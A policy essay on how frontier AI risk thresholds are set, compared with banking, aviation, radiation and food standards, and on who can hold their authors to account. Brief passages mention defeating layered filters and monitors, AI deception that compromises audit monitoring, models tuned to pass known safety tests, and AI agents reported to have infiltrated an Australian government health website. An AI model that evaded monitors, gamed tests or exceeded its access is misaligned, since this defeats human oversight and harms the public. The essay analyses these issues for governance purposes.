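The science was less settled than the American position implies. The experts had relied on a heart study of six healthy men, which the EU's food safety agency had found in 2009 was too small to support a safe intake. But better data might not have changed many votes. Some opponents objected to using drugs to make healthy animals grow leaner, whatever the residues did to people who ate them. On the other side, Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* describes the result as a big win for US, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests.

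Countries fought over these limits because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give them legal effect. Codex standards are voluntary, and Codex doesn't decide whether a country should permit a drug. But since 1995, WTO rules have presumed that a food safety measure is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country that wants more protection has to justify it with a scientific risk assessment. Companies that follow a harmonised standard in the EU get a similar presumption. Agri-Pulse (2012) expected the ractopamine limits to make it easier for exporters to challenge bans like those in the EU and China.

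In the hormone dispute, a Codex standard that had passed by four votes made the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle expensive but didn't force the EU to lift it. The United States and Canada took the EU to the WTO, whose appeal judges ruled in 1998 that countries could choose stricter protection than Codex, but that the EU hadn't based its ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. In 2009 the two sides reached a settlement that let more beef from untreated cattle into the EU.

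Countries whose real objections were about farming or animal welfare had a harder time, because the WTO case depended on evidence about health. If trade rules ever treated an AI threshold the same way, a country that wanted fewer expected deaths than its trading partners would accept might have to present that preference as a scientific disagreement.

### What carries over to AI

| Field | Evidence of past harm | How quickly the hazard changes | Who can check |
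|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Plenty for ordinary loans, little for governments and large banks | Fairly quickly, as banks respond to the rules | Supervisors with access to banks' records |
| Aircraft | Accidents over many millions of flight hours | Slowly | Regulators, who delegate some of the work to manufacturers |
| Radiation | Long-term studies of exposed people | Hardly at all | Inspectors who can measure doses |
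| Food | Experiments on animals and some on people | Hardly at all for a given drug | Any importing country with a laboratory |
| Frontier AI | A few incidents and no mass-casualty attack to count | Within months | Mostly evaluators whom the company lets in |

The British aviation authorities could start from one accident per million hours because enough aircraft had crashed to estimate that rate. There is no comparable record for AI-enabled attacks that kill 10,000 people. The numbers in the earlier example of such an attack were invented, and real estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a threshold like 10^-9 would imply more precision than the estimates have.

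The aviation authorities' way of dividing up risk could still be useful. Instead of letting each new model add 10 expected deaths a year, a regulator could tolerate 10 from all frontier models together. If it assumed there would be no more than 20 models, each could add half an expected death a year. The 20 would be as arbitrary as the 100 failure conditions on Concorde, but the total would stay within the limit as long as companies didn't release more than 20 models.

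AI companies also use several layers of protection, as aircraft designers do. If a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and a separate monitor misses 1 in 100, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, provided their failures are independent. They may not be, because the same disguise might get a request past both. The problem is worse than in aviation, where sensors break by accident, because an attacker is in effect searching for a method that defeats every layer, and can share it with others once it works.

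Stable technology helped the other fields keep their numbers for so long. A millisievert means the same thing as it did in 1990, whereas AI models improve so fast that a test that is hard today may be easy next year. That's a reason to revise AI tests often, but not necessarily the amount of harm people should tolerate. Banking regulators kept the 8% capital requirement for decades while they changed the definition of capital and the ways of measuring risk. Some large changes were easy to miss because the number stayed the same, so a regulator that kept a fixed tolerance for AI harm would also have to publish each change to the tests.

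Banking is probably the closest comparison in another respect, because banks changed their behaviour once the rule existed. AI developers can do the same by training a model with just under 10^25 operations, or by teaching it to do well on a known safety test. The 10^-9 limit doesn't change how an aircraft's wiring behaves, although it might change how the manufacturer behaves.

Inspection is easier to apply to AI, because it depends mostly on law. Bank supervisors visited 12 of the banks in the 2013 exercise to check the results and find out why they differed. A country that imports pork can test it for ractopamine without asking the farmer. UK AISI and CAISI need companies' consent to test a model before release, while the EU's AI Office can demand information and access. Other governments could give their institutes similar powers without waiting for better science. But the 737 MAX shows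 the risk of having such powers and leaving much of the checking to the company. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and FAA staff didn't fully understand the software that caused the crashes.

In all four fields, somebody outside the expert body could also reject its number. Countries could require banks to hold more than 8%, the FAA could find that a calculated 10^-9 wasn't good enough, the United States kept a looser radiation limit, and the EU continued to ban ractopamine. The SEC has a similar power over FINRA's rules. Outside the EU, most AI companies' thresholds have no equivalent check.

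Even a government with the power to reject an AI threshold might gain less by doing so than the EU gained by rejecting the Codex limits. European officials could keep treated beef out of European shops. They could also keep a dangerous model off the European market, but they couldn't stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack a European hospital.

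## Does technical framing hide value choices?

The ICRP admits that its radiation limits rest on value judgements. Critics of AI thresholds say that the people who write them are less open about this. Their charge combines four claims:

1. Safety thresholds contain value choices.
2. Technical bodies present these choices as findings.
3. People don't dispute something they take to be a finding.
4. Those who might suffer the harm therefore lose a say in how much of it to tolerate.

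This is the depoliticisation argument applied to AI thresholds. Any one of its claims can be false while the others are true. For example, a committee might make a value choice and admit it, or a company might hide one from people who would have had no say anyway.

### Choices inside a measurement

The first claim is easy to accept for the final number, since no measurement can settle whether society should tolerate 10 extra deaths a year or 100. The test behind the number also contains value choices, though this is less obvious. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach explain how this happens in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). Many things people want to measure, such as the quality of an employee, can't be observed directly, so somebody has to define the idea, pick something observable to stand in for it, and assume the two are linked. Jacobs and Wallach want people to state and test these assumptions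 before using the result.

*Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), which builds on their work, gives the example of judging employees by their past salaries. If earlier employers underpaid women, this measure will rate women as worse workers, even if the salary records are accurate.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, extend the approach to generative AI. They distinguish the broad idea being measured from its precise definition, the test, and the results. Suppose the broad idea is dangerous hacking ability. A hospital's security chief might define it as breaking into outdated software, and an intelligence agency as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Each could write 40 good tasks, and the same model might complete 30 of the hospital's and only 5 of the agency's. Both results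 would be correct, but the choice of definition would affect who is protected.

Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the levels lets people with different perspectives join the debate over definitions. This seems right, because a hospital's security chief knows which attacks would close the hospital even if she can't write a test for them. But someone has to invite her into that debate before the test is written.

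In other industries the value choice is easier to find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies' value choices are spread across their definitions of capabilities and their choices of baseline.

Not every assumption is a value choice. An experiment could disprove the assumption that the steps of an attack are independent, for example. METR's rule for scoring cheating is a value choice, because the right rule depends on what people are worried about. The first claim therefore holds for every kind of threshold, though not for every input.

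The 2026 thesis *Measuring the Machine* suggests that evaluators should describe models instead of grading them. It compares models' answers with responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries what they believe, and produces a profile for each model. This works well for finding out whose values a chatbot's answers resemble, but an official who has to decide on a release must also judge whether the model is acceptable.

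### Who calls it science

Sheila Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, described how the two sides in American disputes over the environment and public health expose weaknesses in the evidence for a proposed rule. The regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case, because people won't accept the rule as legitimate without one.

Whether a question counts as science or policy determines whether experts or officials answer it, so everyone has a reason to fight over the label. The two sides in the Codex dispute over ractopamine were partly fighting over that label. Jasanoff (2020), in *Judgment Under Siege*, adds that assessments of this kind of risk typically have no single correct outcome that everyone accepts.

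Few people in AI claim that safety thresholds are purely empirical findings. OpenAI openly chose to define severe harm as thousands of deaths. The experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice described compromises and "difficult trade-offs".

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the harsher accusation that AI technologists are trying to set risk tolerances themselves, whereas American safety thresholds have historically come from broad democratic deliberation. The origins of the limits for aircraft and bank capital show that this overstates how democratic the process was. Still, public authorities adopted those limits and could enforce them, whereas at the Seoul summit governments asked AI companies to set thresholds and kept no power to reject them.

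The second claim holds in a weaker form. Technical bodies often give people no place to raise questions of values. CAISI's request for comments on its testing guidance had no obvious place for civil rights groups' concerns, and ISO's rules discount votes against a standard if they come without technical reasons. These procedures make it hard to discuss how many deaths to tolerate, though neither body pretends that the answer is a scientific fact.

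### The dispute over Europe's list of risks

Most company frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, for good reasons. One attack could kill thousands of people, new models might make such an attack easier, and testers can at least try to measure how much easier. Hardly anyone disputes that such an attack would be bad, whereas people disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination.

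But a list drawn up this way will miss harms that are spread thinly across many people. Suppose employers use a model to screen 10 million job applications a year, 2 million of them from a minority group, and it wrongly rejects an extra 1% of that group's applications. None of those 20,000 rejections kills anyone or comes close to OpenAI's or California's definition of severe harm. An evaluation can't settle whether together they matter more than 10 expected deaths a year.

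The drafters of the EU's Code had to make this choice in public. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed six main risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the draft neglected existing harms to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* similarly warned that risks with better recent evidence would get too few resources.

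The third draft, in March 2025, made only four risks compulsory, the same four as in the final Code. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, pointed out that discrimination had moved from the compulsory list to an optional one. The optional list also included privacy, child sexual abuse material, major accidents, the environment and democratic processes. Companies had to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable tier, only for the compulsory risks.

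The drafters' main reason was legal. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces, covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also discriminate, so on this reading discrimination doesn't usually count as a systemic risk.

Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the Act disagreed. Their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code. The signatories came from four party groups and the Council's former Spanish presidency, so the objection crossed party lines. They argued that capabilities determine which models the law covers, and that developers of those models must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

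They were right that the definition mentions fundamental rights. But it also requires the risk itself to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which makes their reading hard to defend. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) made a better argument, which holds even on the drafters' reading. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. If prejudice can grow with a model's abilities, some discrimination may be specific to advanced models.

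The drafters also thought that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, would deal better with the optional risks. CDT replied that those laws have large gaps. The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act, for example, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly bind the company that makes the finished product, which may be unable to fix a bias in the underlying model.

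The drafters' argument is stronger than CDT allowed. They stated on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they expected the Code to cover only 5 to 15 developers. An employer can discriminate just as badly with a cheaper model from a developer outside that group, so a law on recruitment software would cover cases that the Code would miss. Europe probably needs both kinds of rule, since only the developer can correct the model itself.

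CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from over a dozen organisations and experts, quotes the drafters' third reason, which was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework that many companies already had. This would have saved companies work, but it also carried the companies' earlier choice of risks into a public document. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in support of the draft made a meaningful attempt to deal with human rights.

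The drafters' backgrounds may have mattered too. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, introduces the nine experts behind the safety chapter, including a co-founder of UK AISI, a very early member of its staff, and others who had worked on evaluations or AI risk management. People with these careers might think first of catastrophic risks. But the law's wording and pressure from companies would have pushed them in the same direction, so the shorter list doesn't show that their own priorities decided it.

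The final text of July 2025 was a compromise. Developers must now consider five types of risk when they draw up their own lists, including risks to fundamental rights, with discrimination and privacy given as examples. But only the original four risks are compulsory for everyone, and a company can leave discrimination out if it concludes that the risk isn't specific to its model's advanced capabilities. For risks outside the original four, a company can replace the measurable tiers with a different test if tiers are unsuitable.

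The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the politicians who signed the letter, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He and other members of the European Parliament also accused the Commission of allowing late cuts to public transparency and to the rules on assessing risk. Elected politicians therefore disputed the drafters' choice and got part of it changed. They could do this because the drafts were public and they knew the law well enough to notice what was different.

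### Numbers can start an argument

The third claim assumes that technical language discourages dispute. The historian Theodore Porter gives some reasons to expect the opposite. *Trust in Numbers* (Porter, 2020; first published in 1995) argues that governments and businesses rely so heavily on quantitative methods because officials turn to them when others don't trust their judgement. *Ted's Numbers*, a Rounded Globe essay on his work, summarises this as numbers coming from the weakness of state bureaucracies, not their strength.

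Porter's best-known example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. The Corps said that a project's benefits should exceed its costs, and the numbers were supposed to protect its engineers. But as Porter recounts in IAI's *Trust in Numbers*, opponents could hold the engineers to this standard in public hearings and lawsuits. The engineers couldn't defend their makeshift calculations, so they had to develop formal methods.

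xAI's safety framework shows how this could work for AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its criterion for honesty, a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. Anyone can see that and ask why xAI didn't choose 10%. A company that promises a "strong argument" for safety may have higher standards, but critics have much less to object to. The reviewers also noticed that xAI gave no threshold for stopping development, which would have been harder to spot in a vaguer document.

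The best reply to the depoliticisation argument is probably that companies have to decide whether to release their models even without a threshold. If they write nothing down, a few executives make the value choice privately, and outsiders may never learn what level of danger they accepted.

The reply holds only if people can see the number and understand it. The NSA's benchmark will presumably produce a score, but the public can't hold anyone to a secret threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is public, but it doesn't specify how many deaths anyone would tolerate. Even the Corps of Engineers' critics needed time and money to check its calculations.

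Porter's theory would also predict that evaluators without legal power rely more on numbers than companies do, and this is roughly true. METR publishes time horizons with confidence intervals, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly define danger in words. But xAI is an exception, and Anthropic had practical reasons for dropping its fixed tests.

### What the public accepts

Surveys give some idea of what people would choose if experts asked them. The University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. When asked to choose, 72% preferred that the government manage risks rather than drive innovation (UQ News, 2026). 26% feared over-regulation.

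The university compares these expectations with forecasters' estimates that AI has a 2% to 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and concludes that experts consider AI at least 4,000 times more dangerous than flying. The multiple depends on the method. If a catastrophe means the death of a tenth of the world's 8 billion people, a 2% chance by 2100 comes to about 216,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 1,400 times the toll from flying. At 12%, the multiple is about 8,600. The gap is large either way, but even this comparison rests on the kind of assumptions that Jacobs and Wallach want people to state.

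The survey also doesn't show that Australians would accept 150 deaths a year from AI. Most people know that flying is very safe, but few could give the death toll. Passengers also choose to fly, unlike the victims of an AI-enabled attack. And a question about risk or innovation omits the possible harms of delay, such as a later cancer treatment. The survey is good evidence that Australians want caution, but a regulator can't use it to decide whether to set the limit at 10 deaths or 100.

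There is less evidence on whom people trust to decide. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about trust in the government, AI companies and AI systems. People who trusted the government more tended to favour regulation, while those who trusted the companies were less inclined to support restrictions. But the survey was done before most companies had published a safety framework, and the events of 2026 may have changed whom Americans trust.

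In the 2024 survey of AI experts, some respondents doubted that the public knows enough to help set thresholds. The strongest version of this objection applies to values as well as estimates. People can't sensibly choose how much risk to tolerate until they know what they would have to give up, and working that out takes expertise. Someone who demands zero deaths may change their mind after learning that no useful model could meet that limit.

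This is a good reason to have experts prepare the question, but it doesn't mean they should answer it. An evaluator could report that a model adds about 88 expected deaths a year, so it would pass under a limit of 100 but fail under a limit of 10. A citizens' panel or a legislature could then choose between those limits without having to learn virology.

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff suggests that such discussions cover four subjects: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For a hacking threshold, a panel might ask which attacks count, who is least able to recover from one, who profits from the model's release, and how anyone would find out that the threshold was wrong. Ordinary people can contribute to all four. The EU's Code leaves some room for this, since it lists lay interviews, surveys and community consultations among the ways companies can gather information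 about a risk. But companies don't have to use these methods or adopt the risk tolerance that the public prefers.

### When politics takes over

The Fable 5 suspension and the White House's treatment of CAISI suggest the opposite worry, that politicians displaced technical judgement in 2026. The Fable 5 case also suggests that value choices can stay hidden without technical framing. The government treated it as a political question, and people who answer to an elected president decided it. But a few officials and company executives settled the matter among themselves, and the public didn't learn what risk the officials had thought too high or why it later became acceptable.

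Calling a question a matter of national security can therefore shut down a dispute as effectively as calling it scientific, and perhaps more so, since outside scientists can check a published calculation but not a classified one. In 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* had already warned that military priorities in American AI policy were moving decisions about risk away from what individuals would accept and towards what the state wants. That warning fits a benchmark controlled by an intelligence agency, though the NSA may well have chosen a cautious threshold.

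The displacement was only partial, and some accounts of it rely on unnamed sources. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its own tests, apparently without a government order. Technical judgement still mattered a great deal in 2026, but mostly on issues that politicians had not yet taken up.

### Where each claim holds

Elected bodies can overrule experts, which is the other main reply to the depoliticisation argument. A parliament may also have good reasons to delegate a choice in the first place, as many have with interest rates. But it can only correct a choice that it knows about and has the votes to change. How far this protects people depends on who sets the threshold:

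| Route | Do its authors call the value choice a finding? | Can outsiders dispute it? | Who loses a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Rarely | Yes, but vague wording gives them little to attack | Almost nobody, since the public had no say to begin with |
| Guidance from evaluators and institutes | Sometimes, by treating a choice of what to measure as a matter of method | Yes, if they have the expertise | Few people so far, because the guidance sets no thresholds |
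| Formal standards | No, but the rules favour technical objections | Only with time, money and a national body's support | People who can't afford to take part |
| The EU's Code | No, the drafters relied mainly on a reading of the law | Yes, and they got part of it changed | People whose risks aren't on the compulsory list |
| State laws such as California's | No, legislators bargained over the numbers | Yes | People outside the state |
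| The classified US benchmark | Nobody outside can tell | Hardly at all | Nearly everyone |

The charge that experts disguise values as facts is therefore weaker than it first sounds. People most clearly lose a say in the case of the classified benchmark, because it is secret. Formal standards are the next clearest case, mainly because taking part is so expensive. A committee could admit every value judgement in a standard and still leave most of the people it affects with no way to object.

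## Who can be held to account for a threshold

Admitting that a threshold contains a value choice doesn't help much if nobody has to answer objections to it. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, checking whether somebody does means asking whether a forum can question those who set the threshold and whether they could face consequences.

The forum can be a court, a parliament, a professional body or a journalist, and it doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. Many ombudsmen can only investigate and recommend, but a parliament can then put pressure on the minister responsible. The duty to explain can be informal or self-imposed, as when a company volunteers for an audit.

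Some scholars think an actor is accountable as long as it has to explain itself. Bovens disagrees, because an actor that faces no possible consequences is only supplying information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also separates the duty to give reasons, or "answerability", from the consequences that may follow. AI companies publish a lot of explanations, so they look much more accountable on the first view than on Bovens's.

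His definition suggests five questions about any threshold: who can see it, who can see the reasons for it, who can see the test results, who can object, and who can reverse the decision. Reversal is only one possible consequence, but it may matter most to people at risk, since a company can pay a fine and leave the threshold unchanged.

The row on formal standards imagines that a committee has written a threshold, which none has yet done for frontier AI.

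| Route | Who can see the threshold? | Who can see the reasons? | Who can see the results? | Who can object? | Who can reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Anyone | Anyone, in part | Anyone, if the company publishes them | Anyone, but the company needn't reply | The company |
| Formal standards | Anyone who buys the standard | Mostly committee members | The company and its auditor | National bodies, with technical reasons | National bodies, by vote |
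| EU Code | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | The AI Office | The AI Office and its scientific panel | The company, or the Commission if it requires stronger safeguards |
| State law (California) | Anyone | Anyone, apart from redactions | Anyone, in summary | Anyone can complain to the attorney general | The company or the legislature |
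| Classified US test | Cleared officials | Cleared officials | Cleared officials, and others if they choose to share | Officials whom the NSA must consult | The NSA Director or the president |
| Proposed industry authority (SAFA) | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Presumably its members |
| Basel | Anyone | Anyone, though the reasons for 8% are thin | Supervisors, and the public for overall ratios | Anyone, during consultations | The Committee, and any country that wants a higher minimum |
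| Codex | Anyone | Anyone, in the experts' reports | Any country that tests its imports | Member states | Member states by vote, and any country willing to defend a stricter rule |

Under the EU Code, the public largely has to trust the AI Office to ask for results that a company keeps private. If the Office accepts a company's threshold, outsiders may never see enough evidence to dispute it.

California makes more information public but offers less protection against a lenient threshold. The attorney general can punish a company for breaking its own framework or misleading people about catastrophic risk, but not merely for setting a lenient threshold and following it.

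Individuals don't have much say in Basel or Codex standards either, but voters can at least press their own government for a stricter number, whereas with the classified test they don't know what to ask for.

It may also be unclear whom to question, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. At OpenAI, staff pick the tests, outsiders may run some of them, an advisory group judges the results and leadership signs off, so each could blame another for a weak test. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, or each person in proportion to what they did. The EU and California mostly fine the company, so investigators don't have to work out who did what, but the person who chose a weak test is fairly safe from punishment.

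Companies have the opposite complaint, that they answer to several overseers who apply different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. California checks whether a company kept its promises, while the AI Office judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the same evaluation could satisfy one and not the other.

### A disputed score

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 15 of 40 hacking tasks. Its new model completes 14. An outside researcher thinks the test was too easy for the company to pass, because she suspects that the model got only one attempt at each task. If it had a 10% chance of solving each of the 26 failed tasks on any new attempt, four more attempts would add about nine successes:

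26 × (1 − 0.9^4) ≈ 9

The model would then complete about 23 tasks, well above the threshold. But the 10% is the researcher's guess. To check it, she needs the company's logs or a version of the model without safeguards, and attacking the public version may break the company's terms of use. Partly for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal protection for good-faith safety research.

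If the company has only a voluntary framework, she can read its definition of the threshold and whatever it published about the test, which may not include the number of attempts. She can write to the company, which doesn't have to reply, or publish her argument, and bad publicity might persuade the company to run the test again. If the company is Anthropic, she could also write to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of a Risk Report but doesn't have to reply to her either.

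A formal standard would help the researcher if it required five attempts. She would have to buy it, but she could then complain to whoever certified the company. If it allowed a single attempt, she would need to persuade her national standards body to seek a revision, which could take three years.

In the EU, the researcher could send her calculation to the AI Office or a member of its scientific panel. The panel could issue an alert, and the Office could demand the logs and repeat the test with five attempts. This is the route most likely to settle the question, but she would have no right to see what the Office found. If she thought the Office had mishandled her evidence, she could complain to the European Ombudsman, but the Ombudsman can't order a new test.

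In California, the researcher's chances depend on how the company worded its framework. If the framework promised five attempts and the company made one, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If it promised only "rigorous" testing, one attempt might be enough. The researcher can't bring the case herself. An employee with the logs would be in a better position, because the law protects some whistleblowers.

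Under the classified US test, she might not know that the government had tested the model. The NSA could refuse a freedom of information request for the score. A member of Congress with access to classified material could look into it but couldn't tell her what they found.

SAFA's founders haven't announced any way for outsiders to complain. An outsider might be able to complain about an auditor that SAFA had certified. FINRA's appeals process would be a poor model for outsiders' complaints, because it serves firms that FINRA has punished. 李 reports that someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up new bodies. A public complaints process would be an easy way for SAFA to answer that criticism.

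### Reasons and public comment

The simplest remedy is to publish the reasons for a threshold and invite comments before adopting it. This works best when somebody has to respond. An American agency that makes a binding rule generally has to answer significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. CAISI's testing guidance isn't binding, so the civil rights groups that commented on it had no such protection.

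Critics of the EU's Code did better, getting fundamental rights risks partly restored to the Code. But they included politicians who had negotiated the law, so their success is weaker evidence of what an unknown researcher could achieve.

The main drawback of consultation is delay. The Basel Committee first proposed its second capital agreement in June 1999 and finished it in June 2004, after three consultation papers. AI companies would release several generations of frontier models in five years. A regulator could adopt a temporary threshold and consult afterwards, but its officials would then be defending a number they had already chosen. The need for secrecy is a smaller obstacle, since officials can explain why they chose 15 tasks without publishing the tasks.

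### Funding outsiders to write standards

Since 2013, EU law has provided funding for organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standardisation. These organisations can comment on drafts, but only national bodies vote on the final text.

There is little evidence on how well this funding has worked. After more than a decade of it, Corporate Europe Observatory still counted a corporate majority on the European AI committee. However, a consumer expert can improve a clause without outvoting anyone, and no study seems to measure how often this happens.

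Funding also can't produce expertise quickly. If a newcomer needs more than 18 months to learn the process, a one-year grant runs out before they can contribute much. Few people understand both standards procedure and frontier evaluations, and the companies can usually pay them more. Adding people with different aims to a committee will make it slower to agree on a draft, although their disagreements would otherwise come up after the committee had finished.

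### Separating the estimate from the tolerance

Codex asks scientists to estimate the risk and governments to decide how much of it to accept. This division didn't keep the scientific question separate from the political one in the ractopamine dispute, because governments that disliked the limit also had reason to attack the evidence.

British monetary policy divides the work more clearly. The government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate needed to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the governor explained the misses in several open letters but kept his job.

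A government could similarly decide to tolerate 10 extra expected deaths a year and let evaluators work out whether that puts the threshold at 15 hacking tasks or 8. An evaluator that changed the number would have to explain what it had learned about the danger, and couldn't decide on its own to accept more deaths.

But nobody can observe the expected deaths from a model in the way they can compare published inflation with a 2% target. Evaluators could miss their target for years without anyone noticing. The government would therefore need its own experts to question the estimates, and every important change would have to pass through two bodies instead of one.

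### Expiry dates

A threshold can outlast the circumstances it was chosen in. The figure of 10^26 operations remained in use in California after Trump revoked the order it came from. An expiry date would force legislators or officials to defend the number or change it.

American surveillance law suggests that they would usually renew it. Congress set 16 parts of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and let the other two lapse in 2020, after several extensions. The deadlines still forced debates, which had some value.

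If the threshold disappears when a deadline passes without agreement, a company that wants a looser rule has a reason to stall. An automatic switch to a stricter threshold, such as 10 tasks, would instead give that company a reason to help agree on a new number. It would also pressure regulators to accept a bad compromise, so the stricter threshold should be one that companies could tolerate for a few months.

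Audit results can expire too. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse or lose status when a company makes a change that undermines it, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter. They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to count. Frequent reviews would also take up the time of experts who could be testing new models.

### Four levels of audit

Most of these remedies still leave outsiders relying on what companies report. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check companies' safety and security claims using confidential information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors trust much of what the company says at the lower levels and look for deliberate deception at the highest. The cost figures are the researchers' own very uncertain estimates, and the dates are what they expected in January 2026.

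| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What it can still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with some filters on or off, and limited internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out, or any intentional concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, unredacted safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
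| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

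The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Its dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon.

In the disputed hacking case, an AAL-2 auditor could read the logs and repeat the company's test. If the auditor, like the company, allowed only one attempt per task, the model would probably score about 14 again. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures. Even a good auditor could only establish whether the model completes 15 tasks, and somebody else would have to decide whether 15 is too many.

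They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because it might have a riskier internal version of the model or change its filters a week after the audit. Wider access lets more people see trade secrets, which they could leak. Auditors can work on company premises under confidentiality agreements, but those agreements also limit what auditors can tell the public.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

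An auditor that a company chooses and pays may worry about losing the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire certified auditors to measure their emissions. The state already limited factories to three consecutive years with one audit firm and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors skipped some of the measurements.

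The two-year experiment covered 473 factories in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned half of the factories in each region to a new system with four changes:

- Each factory got a randomly assigned auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent inspectors repeated about 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

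Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

The repeat readings would make systematic cheating risky. If an auditor falsified 10 readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, inspectors would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they couldn't experimentally separate the effects of each change. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

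A score of 14 against a threshold of 15 resembles those readings just below the limit, though one such score proves nothing. If many models scored 13 or 14 and hardly any scored 15 or 16, a regulator would have good reason to repeat the tests.

Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI because there are so few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier models. Some used to work for the companies they would audit, or hold shares in them. A long ban on auditing a former employer would protect independence but could exclude some of the best experts. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that might carry out these audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in expanding the field as well as experience of its problems.

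They suggest that insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay instead, but they don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. The White House accord still lets companies hire their own auditors. For the classified US test, Mingyan Liu's proposal in the Federation of American Scientists article would use government-funded research centres, which would avoid relying on developers' money but take some extra time and resources.

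Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to a post by Amodei that ETV Bharat reproduces. Permanent access would let them follow changes that a three-week test would miss. But access alone wouldn't make them independent if Anthropic could choose and replace them.

Australia could settle these questions before companies get used to choosing their own evaluators. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. The same day, it released a review of how OpenAI agents had infiltrated an Australian government health website, and called the disclosure of the incident inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the thresholds, definitions and penalties are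 still undecided. Legislators could require the new regulator to assign the evaluators, pay them through a levy and publish its reasons for each threshold.
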